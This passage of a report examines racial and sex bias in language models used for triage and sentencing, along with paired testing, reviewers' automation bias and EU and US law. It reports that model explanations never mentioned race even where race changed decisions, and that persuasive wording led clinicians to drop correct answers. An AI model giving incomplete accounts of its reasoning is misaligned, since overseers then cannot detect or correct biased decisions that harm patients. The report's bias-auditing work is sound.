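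Prompts may be more useful when combined with training. In Poulain and colleagues' pain cases, differences between groups were generally smallest for models that had been through the fairness training and also received worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

Another simple remedy, masking, removes group markers before the model sees the case. DeepSeek-V3.1's bias against women in triage disappeared when Young and Matthews removed the patient's name, age and sex. But a case often contains other clues to a person's group. The models tested by Hofmann and colleagues judged speakers by dialect alone, and a lawyer can't rewrite a defendant's statement in standard English without altering evidence. Hall and colleagues cite a 2019 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which software that guessed people's occupations from their biographies was still biased by gender after names and pronouns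 were removed.

A patient's history can have a similar effect. Jarrett and colleagues' models gave lower priority to patients with many previous visits or a history of psychiatric emergencies. Removing race from the record would not stop this from harming groups whose records more often contain such details, and removing the history as well would hide facts that a doctor may need. Masking race might even increase bias if a model avoids stereotypes only when it detects race. The steering experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests this is possible, because it reduced stereotyped answers by making race more explicit to the model.

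Masking also removes information that should affect the decision. In the invented headache example, half of the men with the symptoms had a tumour, compared with one in eight of the women. Tumours were equally common in both sexes, so there would be four women with these symptoms for every man, and a model that didn't know the patient's sex would estimate a 20% chance of a tumour for everyone. Suppose the hospital sends patients to the emergency room if that chance is at least 25%. A model that knows the patient's sex would send all of the men and none of the women. The masked model would treat the sexes equally, but it would send nobody and so miss the men's tumours as well as the women's.

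Hiding a patient's sex from the model makes more sense when sex has no bearing on the decision, as with pain relief for a broken wrist. When a woman with a severe headache might be pregnant, hiding her sex could also hide the possible pregnancy that makes her case urgent.

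## Testing a system and relying on human review

A hospital or court can't assume that a developer's bias correction will work on its own cases, so it needs to test the finished system with the same instructions, documents and settings its staff will use. A paired test suits this purpose because it doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data. Many institutions also rely on a doctor or judge to catch whatever the test misses, but experiments suggest that professionals often follow biased advice.

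### Running a paired test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model recommends CT scans less often for poor patients. It takes 1,000 cases from its own records, including many in which the need for a scan is debatable, because models tend to show the most bias when the facts are ambiguous. Staff then write two versions of each case, identical except that the patient has a high income in version A and a low income in version B.

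Real records rarely state a patient's income, so the test should also use indirect markers such as an address or a job. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) studied triage bias that arises through such details. For race, the usual indirect marker is a name. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) cites a field experiment in which résumés under the names Emily or Greg drew 50% more callbacks than identical ones under the names Lakisha or Jamal. A name can also suggest class or age, so a test needs several names for each group.

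Before it sees any of the model's answers, the hospital should decide which differences it would accept. *Context is all you need* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) proposes six questions for deciding. The first three are whether anyone can name a medical mechanism, whether the association would persist without discrimination, and whether more direct information is available. The other three are whether the patient has the specific finding that the mechanism requires, whether a guideline supports the difference, and what harm a mistake would do in each direction. For example, a Black patient's ancestry may be a reason to test for sickle cell disease, but it does not justify making that patient wait longer for pain relief.

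Gorenshtein and colleagues therefore recommend adding causally coherent pairs to the ordinary ones. In a causally coherent pair, the medical facts that depend on the group marker change with it, and the correct answer may change too. A model that ignored sex would score perfectly on ordinary pairs but could fail on these.

Each version needs several runs, because most models' answers vary even when the prompt doesn't. If a model recommends a scan with probability $p$ each time, two runs of the same text will disagree with probability

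$$2p(1-p)$$

which is 9.5% when $p$ is only 0.05. The hospital can run each version an odd number of times and take the majority answer. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Scan in version B | No scan in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Scan in version A | 400 | 60 |
| No scan in version A | 30 | 510 |

The model recommended a scan for 46% of the high-income versions and 43% of the low-income ones, a net gap of 3 points, and its answer changed in 9% of pairs. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, shows whether the changes lean in one direction:

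$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-30)^2}{90} = 10$$

Here $b$ is the number of pairs with a scan only in version A, and $c$ the number with a scan only in version B. If income had no effect, the 90 changed pairs would split about evenly. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in 5% of tests and a value of 10 or more in about one test in 600. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 1 to 5 points, so the gap's direction is much more certain than its size.

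Repeated runs of the same case should not count as extra patients. If the hospital ran each case three times and treated the results as 3,000 separate pairs, the counts would rise to about 180 and 90 and the statistic to 30, even though no new cases had been added.

Now suppose that 60 pairs get a scan only in version A and another 60 only in version B. The gap between the group averages and McNemar's statistic are both zero, so neither would show that 12% of pairs change. To find out whether income matters, the hospital has to repeat the same version and see how often the majority answer changes. If it changes in 12% of cases, the model is simply unstable. If it changes in only 3%, income is altering answers in both directions, and a breakdown by symptom might show that poor patients lose scans for headaches and gain them for abdominal pain.

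To tell which version's answer was right, the hospital needs a reference, such as a guideline or the judgement of several doctors who read each case without the income marker. If most of the 60 patients scanned only in version A needed a scan, the model is denying poor patients necessary care. If most of them didn't, it is giving rich patients needless radiation. For a sentencing tool, the reference could be the range the law allows, together with sentences from several judges who don't know the defendant's group.

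The hospital should keep its test cases private so that developers can't train on them, and rerun the same cases after every change to the model, its instructions or the documents it uses. Gorenshtein and colleagues also recommend scheduled retests of unchanged systems, because guidelines and patients change over time.

### Testing a team of models

Some developers have several models discuss a case before answering, hoping that the group will correct individual mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) ran paired tests on such teams with 120 real emergency cases. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first answered alone, then revised their answers over two rounds after seeing some of the other copies' answers. A final call to the model combined the results. They tested five models and four arrangements of which copies could see whose answers, and ran each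 combination three times.

One case was a 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest who had a fever two days after a medical procedure. When he was described as White, all five copies of Qwen3 put him at level 3 on the five-level triage scale. When he was described as Black, three copies chose the more urgent level 2 and two chose level 3. Those two switched to level 2 after seeing the others' answers, so the five copies were unanimous on each version but assigned different levels.

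Each of the 20 combinations rated Black patients as more urgent on average. When every copy of Qwen3 could see all the others' answers, the team rated the Black version as more urgent in 23 of 360 pairs and the White version in 6. McNemar's statistic for those counts is about 10, but each case was run three times. If the three runs always agreed, the statistic should be 3.3, which is not significant. The consistency across models is better evidence. For example, the Llama teams rated the Black version as more urgent in 70 pairs and the White version in none.

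Several ordinary checks would have missed this bias. The teams' decisions were about equally close to the hospital's recorded triage levels for both versions. In a separate run, Qwen3 and Mistral explained their answers, and none of the 1,983 explanations for the differing decisions mentioned race. However, a paired test on the individual models would have found the bias, because it was already present in their first answers.

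Wang and colleagues also conclude that every model has at least one arrangement that amplifies the bias, but their data support this poorly. The copies gave their first answers before any discussion, so the arrangement could not have affected those answers. Yet the average gap in Mistral's first answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 triage levels across the four arrangements. This chance variation is larger than any of the reported amplification. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 levels both before and after discussion. Discussion did not remove the bias, but there is little sign that it increased it.

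Late corrections did no better. Telling the model to be fair at the final step, or hiding the patient's race from that step, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels because the copies' triage levels already reflected race. Warning every copy about stereotypes widened the average gap in all five models, and in Phi-4 it rose from 0.033 to 0.078. The warning may have drawn the models' attention to race and made them more cautious about Black patients, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

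The researchers' remedy gives each of the five copies a different version of the patient's record, which states the race as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or leaves it out. When every copy could see all the others' answers, the gap between the copies reading the Black and White versions fell by 67% to 94%. Giving all five copies the version without race is simpler and was about as accurate, and it guarantees the same decision whatever race the original record states. Neither method has been shown to work against indirect markers.

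### What it means to rate Black patients as more urgent

A bias that moves Black patients up the queue can do harm, even if it seems to compensate for worse care elsewhere. The gap is small, equivalent to about four more patients in every hundred moving up one level, but emergency departments have limited staff and beds, so moving one patient up usually makes another wait. Wang and colleagues add that unnecessary tests and admissions carry medical risks.

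White patients may be the ones the models rate wrongly. Most of the models rated patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so the extra urgency they gave Black patients tended to bring those ratings closer to the recorded level. The Qwen3 team underrated 42% of the patients with a recorded level and overrated 14%. If those records are right, a White man with a post-operative fever would wait too long. But the nurses' recorded levels may be biased too.

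The models also usually rated Hispanic and Asian patients as more urgent than White ones. Naming a minority could raise the urgency rating, or the word "White" could lower it, and a comparison with the version that states no race would help to distinguish these effects. Even if nurses do underrate Black patients, the model cannot identify which ones, so any adjustment to compensate would often go to the wrong patients.

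### Whether professionals catch biased advice

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* concludes that clinicians must be "the ultimate safeguard" because models can't reliably correct themselves. This is difficult because a doctor normally sees one patient and one recommendation at a time. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a reviewer has to know what the unbiased decision would have been to recognize a biased one.

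In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians enough information to discover that a system was wrong about a group. In the first experiment, 105 doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. In fact, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately.

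The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct figure for both was 50. Their estimate for the second group was almost exactly right, but they had still withheld a useful drug from many of those patients. In a second experiment with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, yet the doctors gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2.

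A wrong label can produce results that seem to confirm it. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others:

$$0.893 \times 0.7 + 0.107 \times 0.2 \approx 0.65$$
$$0.557 \times 0.7 + 0.443 \times 0.2 \approx 0.48$$

The groups' overall recovery differs only because the second group receives treatment less often. A hospital that compared only overall recovery would conclude that the system was right. To see the mistake, it would have to compare patients who received the same treatment.

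These doctors had much less information than they would have in a clinic, and they had no particular reason to distrust the system. The labels also did not correspond to race or sex. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public. The labels in that earlier work weren't presented as coming from an AI, so the problem may be trust in classifications generally.

In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased system. They followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased. The fair system's recommendations reduced gender bias, but the professionals' bias by nationality remained. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent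 discrimination and may perpetuate it. This experiment is the best recent evidence on whether professionals correct biased advice, although it did not test decisions in medicine or law.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) shows that biased AI advice can create bias in people's hiring decisions. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 528 Americans chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the advice moderately favored either group, they followed it. When the advice was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than the advice.

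The closest evidence on clinicians is older and comes from a 2023 study described in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Some of the models in the study were deliberately biased, such as by predicting pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These models reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Healthcare Dive reports that explanations highlighting parts of the X-ray recovered only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

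### How wording changes a decision

A language model gives persuasive text along with its answer, and that text can mislead. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model may give the same answer for two groups but add assumptions about one group's lifestyle or sensitivity to pain, which could affect how a clinician interprets the case. A paired test should therefore compare explanations as well as recommendations.

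Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, studied the effect of wording more generally. They define the harm as

$$R^*_\ell - R_\ell$$

where $\ell$ is the wording, $R^*_\ell$ is the average result for a perfectly rational reader, and $R_\ell$ is the average result for the actual reader. In their experiment, 162 people who reported medical training or experience answered questions from the American medical licensing exam, read a model's analysis and could then change their answers.

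Participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases, averaged over eight models. One participant abandoned the right answer to a question about earwax in a patient who reported hearing well, because the model wrote that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss. But the models raised participants' overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. With GPT-5.1, participants corrected a wrong answer in 25.6% of cases and abandoned a right one in 2.4%.

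The 2.81% probably includes harm from false content as well as from wording, since participants who started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong and 5.6% when it was right. To isolate wording, Cheng and colleagues had several models present the same facts to two simulated readers, one rational and one prone to common biases. The rational reader was up to 6.4 points more accurate than the biased one with the small models' wording, but the difference was less than one point with the larger models' wording. Both readers were language models, so this is weak evidence about doctors.

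The experiment also included one 8-billion-parameter model at two training stages. The harmful rate fell from 6.6% after SFT to 3.2% after DPO, but the rate of helpful changes also fell, from 15.1% to 10.1%. The harmful rates are based on only a handful of answers, too few to show whether preference training makes a model's wording safer.

### When human review helps

People can often correct advice that contains a recognizable mistake, but training alone doesn't ensure that they will. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six cases. Doctors who could consult advice with errors planted in three cases scored 14 points lower than those who could consult error-free advice. Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which misleading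 suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Warnings can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) told some doctors how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and put a traffic light beside each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those without the warnings. But the traffic light showed the average of three other models' ratings, so it might stay green for a biased recommendation if all the models shared the bias, as the three models in Wong's triage experiment did.

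Another option is to hide a system's least certain advice, but *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this made clinicians miss more cases. In the experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected an AI less often when a correction took extra work. A hospital that requires doctors to justify every departure from the model's advice, but not their agreement with it, may therefore make them less likely to correct the model's errors.

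Reviewers can also add their own prejudice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a sentencing study in which judges' departures from algorithmic advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. In another study, some judges made better decisions than the algorithm, so review can help if the right people do it. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters improved on a biased system. The gender fairness score was at most 0.699 for the AI's recommendations alone and 0.791 after recruiters had reviewed them. Recruiters choose from a list of candidates, so they can see an imbalance more easily than a doctor with one patient can.

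A hospital could similarly run each case in two versions and alert its doctors when the advice changes. In the scan example, this would flag 90 of the 1,000 cases, or 120 in the variant of the example where the averages look equal. Gorenshtein and colleagues propose a comparable system that would show disputed recommendations to a clinician and record what happened, but they haven't built it. Doctors might ignore the alerts, particularly if random variation caused many of them.

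To find out whether review works, a hospital has to test the doctors and the model together. A doctor who saw both versions of a case would recognize the test, so different doctors should get each version at random. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* used this design with 50 physicians, who assessed chest pain in either a white man or a Black woman before and after reading GPT-4's advice. The advice made their decisions more accurate without adding racial or gender bias. The advice wasn't deliberately biased, however, so the trial doesn't show that physicians would correct biased advice. A hospital could test this by repeating the trial with recommendations that its own paired test found to be biased.

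## What the law requires

Lawmakers regulate AI in medicine and justice mainly by how it is used rather than how it was trained, and few rules mention preference training. As of December 2026, the EU had passed detailed duties on bias, but they did not yet apply. American hospitals already had a duty to look for discrimination in clinical tools. Courts in the United States and England relied largely on guidance.

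### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current definitions. A system is high-risk if it is a product that needs a third-party assessment, as some medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product (Article 6(1)). It is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III (Article 6(2)).

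| Use of a language model | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Ranking emergency patients or emergency calls by urgency | High-risk |
| Deciding for a public authority who is eligible for healthcare | High-risk |
| Recommending a diagnosis or treatment | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs third-party assessment |
| Managing medical appointments | Not high-risk |
| Assessing for the police how reliable evidence is, or who may reoffend | High-risk |
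| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned since February 2025 |
| Helping a judge to interpret facts or law, or to apply the law to a case | High-risk |
| Advising a lawyer's client or a divorcing parent | Not on the list |

Some of these boundaries come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. The draft is not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the draft treats a system that prioritises emergency department patients as high-risk even if it makes no formal clinical assessment, but excludes tools that transcribe emergency calls.

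Small differences in purpose can change whether a system is classed as high-risk. In an example from the European Commission, a public authority's system that invites people to a mammogram is high-risk if it also checks whether they are eligible. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is generally not high-risk.

The Act also exempts a listed use if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. A tool that drafts witness statements might avoid the strict duties through this exemption, or because drafting is not on the list. Yet a biased phrase in a draft could affect the charge and the sentence, as Calder and colleagues' examples from England and Wales show.

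### Data, bias and oversight

Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its training data for biases that could harm people's health, affect their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The duties also cover how the provider collected and labelled the data and what it assumed the data would measure. A provider that treats a contractor's preference as a measure of good medical advice would therefore have to state and defend that assumption.

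Preference labels appear to fall under these rules, because the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters". In RLHF, the labels shape the language model through the reward, so a developer could argue only weakly that they trained just the reward model, which the finished product may not contain.

The Act sets no numerical limit for bias and doesn't specify whether to test for equal averages, equal error rates or calibration. A model could meet one of these criteria and fail another, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did in Young and Matthews' triage audit. Regulators might accept different criteria for similar products until technical standards or court rulings settle the matter.

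Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not expressly require anyone to test whether those people catch biased advice, and the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments mostly did not catch it.

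### When the duties start

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. A triage tool may belong to both groups. The amended Act requires a tool in both groups to follow the device assessment procedure but sets no separate starting date for it. The plain wording suggests that the December 2027 date applies.

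A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A new round of preference training might count as a significant change, because it can alter how the model treats different groups, but regulators have yet to test this.

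Article 4a, which already applies, allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as a patient's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A hospital can run a paired test on synthetic or anonymised cases, so it would struggle to justify using identifiable records for one. It might need identifiable records to find out whether real patients from two ethnic groups fared differently. The article does not require deployers to look for bias.

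Until the new dates arrive, EU data-protection law offers some protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations to make solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The ban has exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises, with tighter conditions for health data. A separate directive on police and criminal justice data contains a similar ban.

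Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to a decision that a nurse or official has signed. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model's triage level that nurses almost always accept. But if the nurses genuinely reconsider each case, Article 22 doesn't apply, even if the model's bias still influences them.

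### American rules for clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term covers anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from software to a paper flowchart for triage.

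Since May 2025, hospitals under the rule have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This wording suits older risk scores, which have a fixed list of inputs, but a language model takes in whatever is in the record. If the record states the patient's sex, the duty seems clearly to apply. If the model's output varies with dialect, a name or a history of frequent visits, the hospital could argue that none of its inputs "measures" race. The hospital might then have no specific duty to look for the problem, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

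In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that counted gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them. HHS will therefore not use those parts against a model that too often refers transgender patients for mental health assessments, a disparity found in healthcare tests. The rule's duties concerning race, age and disability remain.

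The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software as a medical device unless it meets four conditions set by a 2016 law. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains.

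A language model may not meet this last condition, because its explanation may leave out what influenced the answer. In Wang and colleagues' triage experiment, the explanations never mentioned race, even when it had changed the decision. A doctor can check the medical argument in such an explanation, but can't tell from it whether race influenced the decision.

The FDA's current guidance, dated January 2026, sets out the agency's interpretation and, like all FDA guidance, does not bind companies. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that existing device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers if it meets the definition of a device. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight, so emergency triage software is unlikely to be exempt.

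| Use of a language model | Section 1557 rule on clinical tools | FDA device rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking emergency patients for nurses | Applies | Probably apply |
| Summarising guidelines that a doctor can check | Applies | Probably do not apply |
| Interpreting an X-ray | Applies | Apply |
| Billing or scheduling | Does not apply, though the general ban does | Generally do not apply |
| Advising someone at home through a consumer app | Usually does not apply unless a covered hospital or insurer offers the app | Depend on what the developer intends and advertises |

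The two sets of rules place responsibility on different organisations. Section 1557 binds the hospital, even if the developer built the bias into the model. The FDA mainly regulates the company that makes or sells a device, and a developer that doesn't market its chatbot for medical use may avoid device regulation. Software outside the device definition doesn't have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after sale (Haynes Boone, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026).

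### Courts in the United States and England

The leading American decision on algorithms in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account.

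The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers and the public records behind the score, and that the judge had given other reasons for the prison term. It accepted the use of sex as a factor in the score because men and women reoffend at different rates, and a tool that ignored this would be less accurate. But it held that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports that contain a score must also carry a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minorities, and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population.

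The ruling binds only courts in Wisconsin, and its reasoning applies poorly to language models. Loomis could at least see the questionnaire, and the same answers would give the same score each time. A defendant can't list the inputs that influenced a chatbot's recommendation, and running the chatbot again may produce a different recommended sentence. A written warning may also do little good, since a general warning doesn't identify the cases in which the advice is wrong.

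Under American guidance on generative AI, judges and court staff should verify what a model produces. The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 permits the use of generative AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. California went further with a binding rule that required any court allowing generative AI to adopt a policy by December 2025. The policy must prohibit using the technology to discriminate unlawfully and require staff to take reasonable steps to correct errors and remove biased content. Staff can remove an insulting phrase, but when bias makes a prison sentence three months too long, the text contains no biased wording for them to remove.

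Senior judges in England and Wales issued guidance on AI in December 2023 and revised it in April and October 2025. It describes AI as potentially useful for summaries and administrative work but advises against using it for legal analysis. Under the guidance, judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name. It also warns that a model's answers will reflect errors and biases in its training data, though alignment might reduce them. Alignment can also add bias, as it did against older applicants in Bone and colleagues' hiring test.

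Police forces and public hospitals in England have a stronger duty under the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by never trying to establish whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court held that the manufacturer's refusal to share its training data did not excuse the force. The same reasoning should apply to a force that buys a language model to draft statements. The duty doesn't apply to judges when they decide cases, because the Act exempts judicial functions.

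### A hospital buys a model for triage

Suppose a hospital buys access to a general-purpose aligned model, instructs it to assign triage levels, and shows the results to nurses. The developer sells the model for general office work and has never advertised it for medicine.

Once the high-risk duties apply, an EU hospital that uses a general-purpose AI system for triage would be responsible for testing it, because Article 25 of the AI Act treats an organisation that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one as its provider. The hospital would have to examine the data, document the system and certify that it complies. It could certify an Annex III triage system without an outside assessor, but a medical device may need one. If the hospital instead bought a finished triage product built on the same model, the software company that sold it would be the provider, and the hospital would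 have the lighter duties of a deployer.

The original developer must normally help the new provider. According to the European Union, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the hospital with a provider's duties and little of the information needed to fulfil them, in which case it should choose another model.

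In the United States, Section 1557 would require the hospital to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination. The rule doesn't prescribe a paired test, but running one on its own cases would help the hospital show that its efforts were reasonable. The rule gives the developer no equivalent duty to the hospital, so the hospital should demand information and testing rights in the contract.

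Almost nobody outside the developer can see the preference data. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and give technical information to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also describe their alignment and fine-tuning to the Commission on request. None of these documents has to include the individual preference comparisons. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can demand a high-risk system's training data from its provider, but in this example the provider is the hospital, which never had the data. Equality bodies can request documents through the same authorities. A patient has no right under the Act to inspect the comparisons and would have to seek them through a lawsuit.

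Access to the system may matter more to the patient than access to the labels. Running her case again with the sex changed could show why the model gave a particular answer, which the comparisons wouldn't. She would need the hospital to have kept the exact prompt, the model version and the settings. The AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short for someone who discovers much later that she was wrongly told to wait.

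Wong's experiment gives an idea of what such a test could prove. Suppose the patient is a woman of 25 with headaches and blurred vision, and the model advises an appointment. Let $s_m$ be the share of runs in which the model sends a man with the same symptoms to the emergency room and $s_w$ the share in which it sends a woman. Of the women who don't get that advice, the share who would have got it as men is at least

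$$\frac{s_m - s_w}{1 - s_w}$$

On Wong's figures, this is 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 64% for GPT-5.4-mini and 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. English and American civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not. The patient could use these figures to show that her sex probably changed the advice from Claude or GPT, but not from Gemini. She would need many more runs, however, because thirty per patient leave a wide margin of error, particularly for GPT.

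The patient would still have to show that the nurse relied on the advice and that going to the emergency room would have saved her sight. A negligence claim might be simpler, because the hospital is at fault if any competent nurse would have recognised an emergency, regardless of what the model would have told a man.

EU discrimination law shifts the burden of proof to the hospital once a patient establishes facts that suggest discrimination by race or sex. A paired test could supply those facts. However, the directive on sex discrimination in services notes that different healthcare for men and women is not discrimination when it results from physical differences between them. The hospital would cite the higher rate of intracranial hypertension in young women, and the outcome would depend on whether that rate justified the wait.

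A revised EU law on defective products will also help patients who suffer physical harm. It explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, if a company refuses, can presume that its product was defective. The law does not cover discrimination that causes no injury or other recognised damage.

American patients face a harder task because private claimants in race cases must prove intentional discrimination under the civil rights law on which Section 1557 draws. Courts have disagreed about whether Section 1557 itself requires less. It is unclear whether a hospital intends to discriminate if it uses software without knowing that the software reacts to race. A hospital would be easier to sue if it kept using the software after a paired test had shown the problem. This gives a cautious hospital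 a perverse reason not to test, although the duty to make reasonable efforts discourages this. Defendants challenging a sentence face a similar problem, except in California, where the Racial Justice Act allows statistical evidence.

### Stricter duties or lighter ones

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, believes the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she describes the 2026 changes to the Act as more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late, many countries had not set up the necessary authorities, and starting on time could have raised costs significantly.

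*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. At the higher figure, an emergency department with 50,000 patients a year would pay about 81 cents per patient in the first year, while a clinic with 2,000 patients would pay about €20 per patient. The cost is therefore a much better argument for giving small institutions shared testing or simpler forms than for exempting large hospitals.

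Delay can harm patients too. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, models made people with medical training more accurate on exam questions. If a model brought similar gains to real care, keeping it out of hospitals for a year could lead to more deaths than its bias would, including among the groups it treats worse. American regulators have been receptive to this kind of argument. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that, according to the FDA's commissioner, the agency's 2026 guidance was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They also note that the FDA issued it without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

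The argument assumes that the model improves care in the hospital that uses it, which is what a test would establish. Exam results don't show whether a triage model sends the right patients to the emergency room, and an average gain can hide a loss for one group. The best reason for a duty to test before use is that complaints and lawsuits will expose few of these errors. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

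Supporters of stricter duties also argue for placing them on developers, because a developer can test its preference data and reward model once for all its customers. Each hospital would have to test the model from the outside and could not fix the problems it found. But the developer's test can't replace a local one, so a sensible division would have developers test for bias during training and disclose the results, and hospitals run paired tests on their own cases. The AI Act comes close to this when a company sells a finished triage product, but its exception for developers that rule out high-risk use leaves a gap when a hospital adapts a general-purpose model itself.
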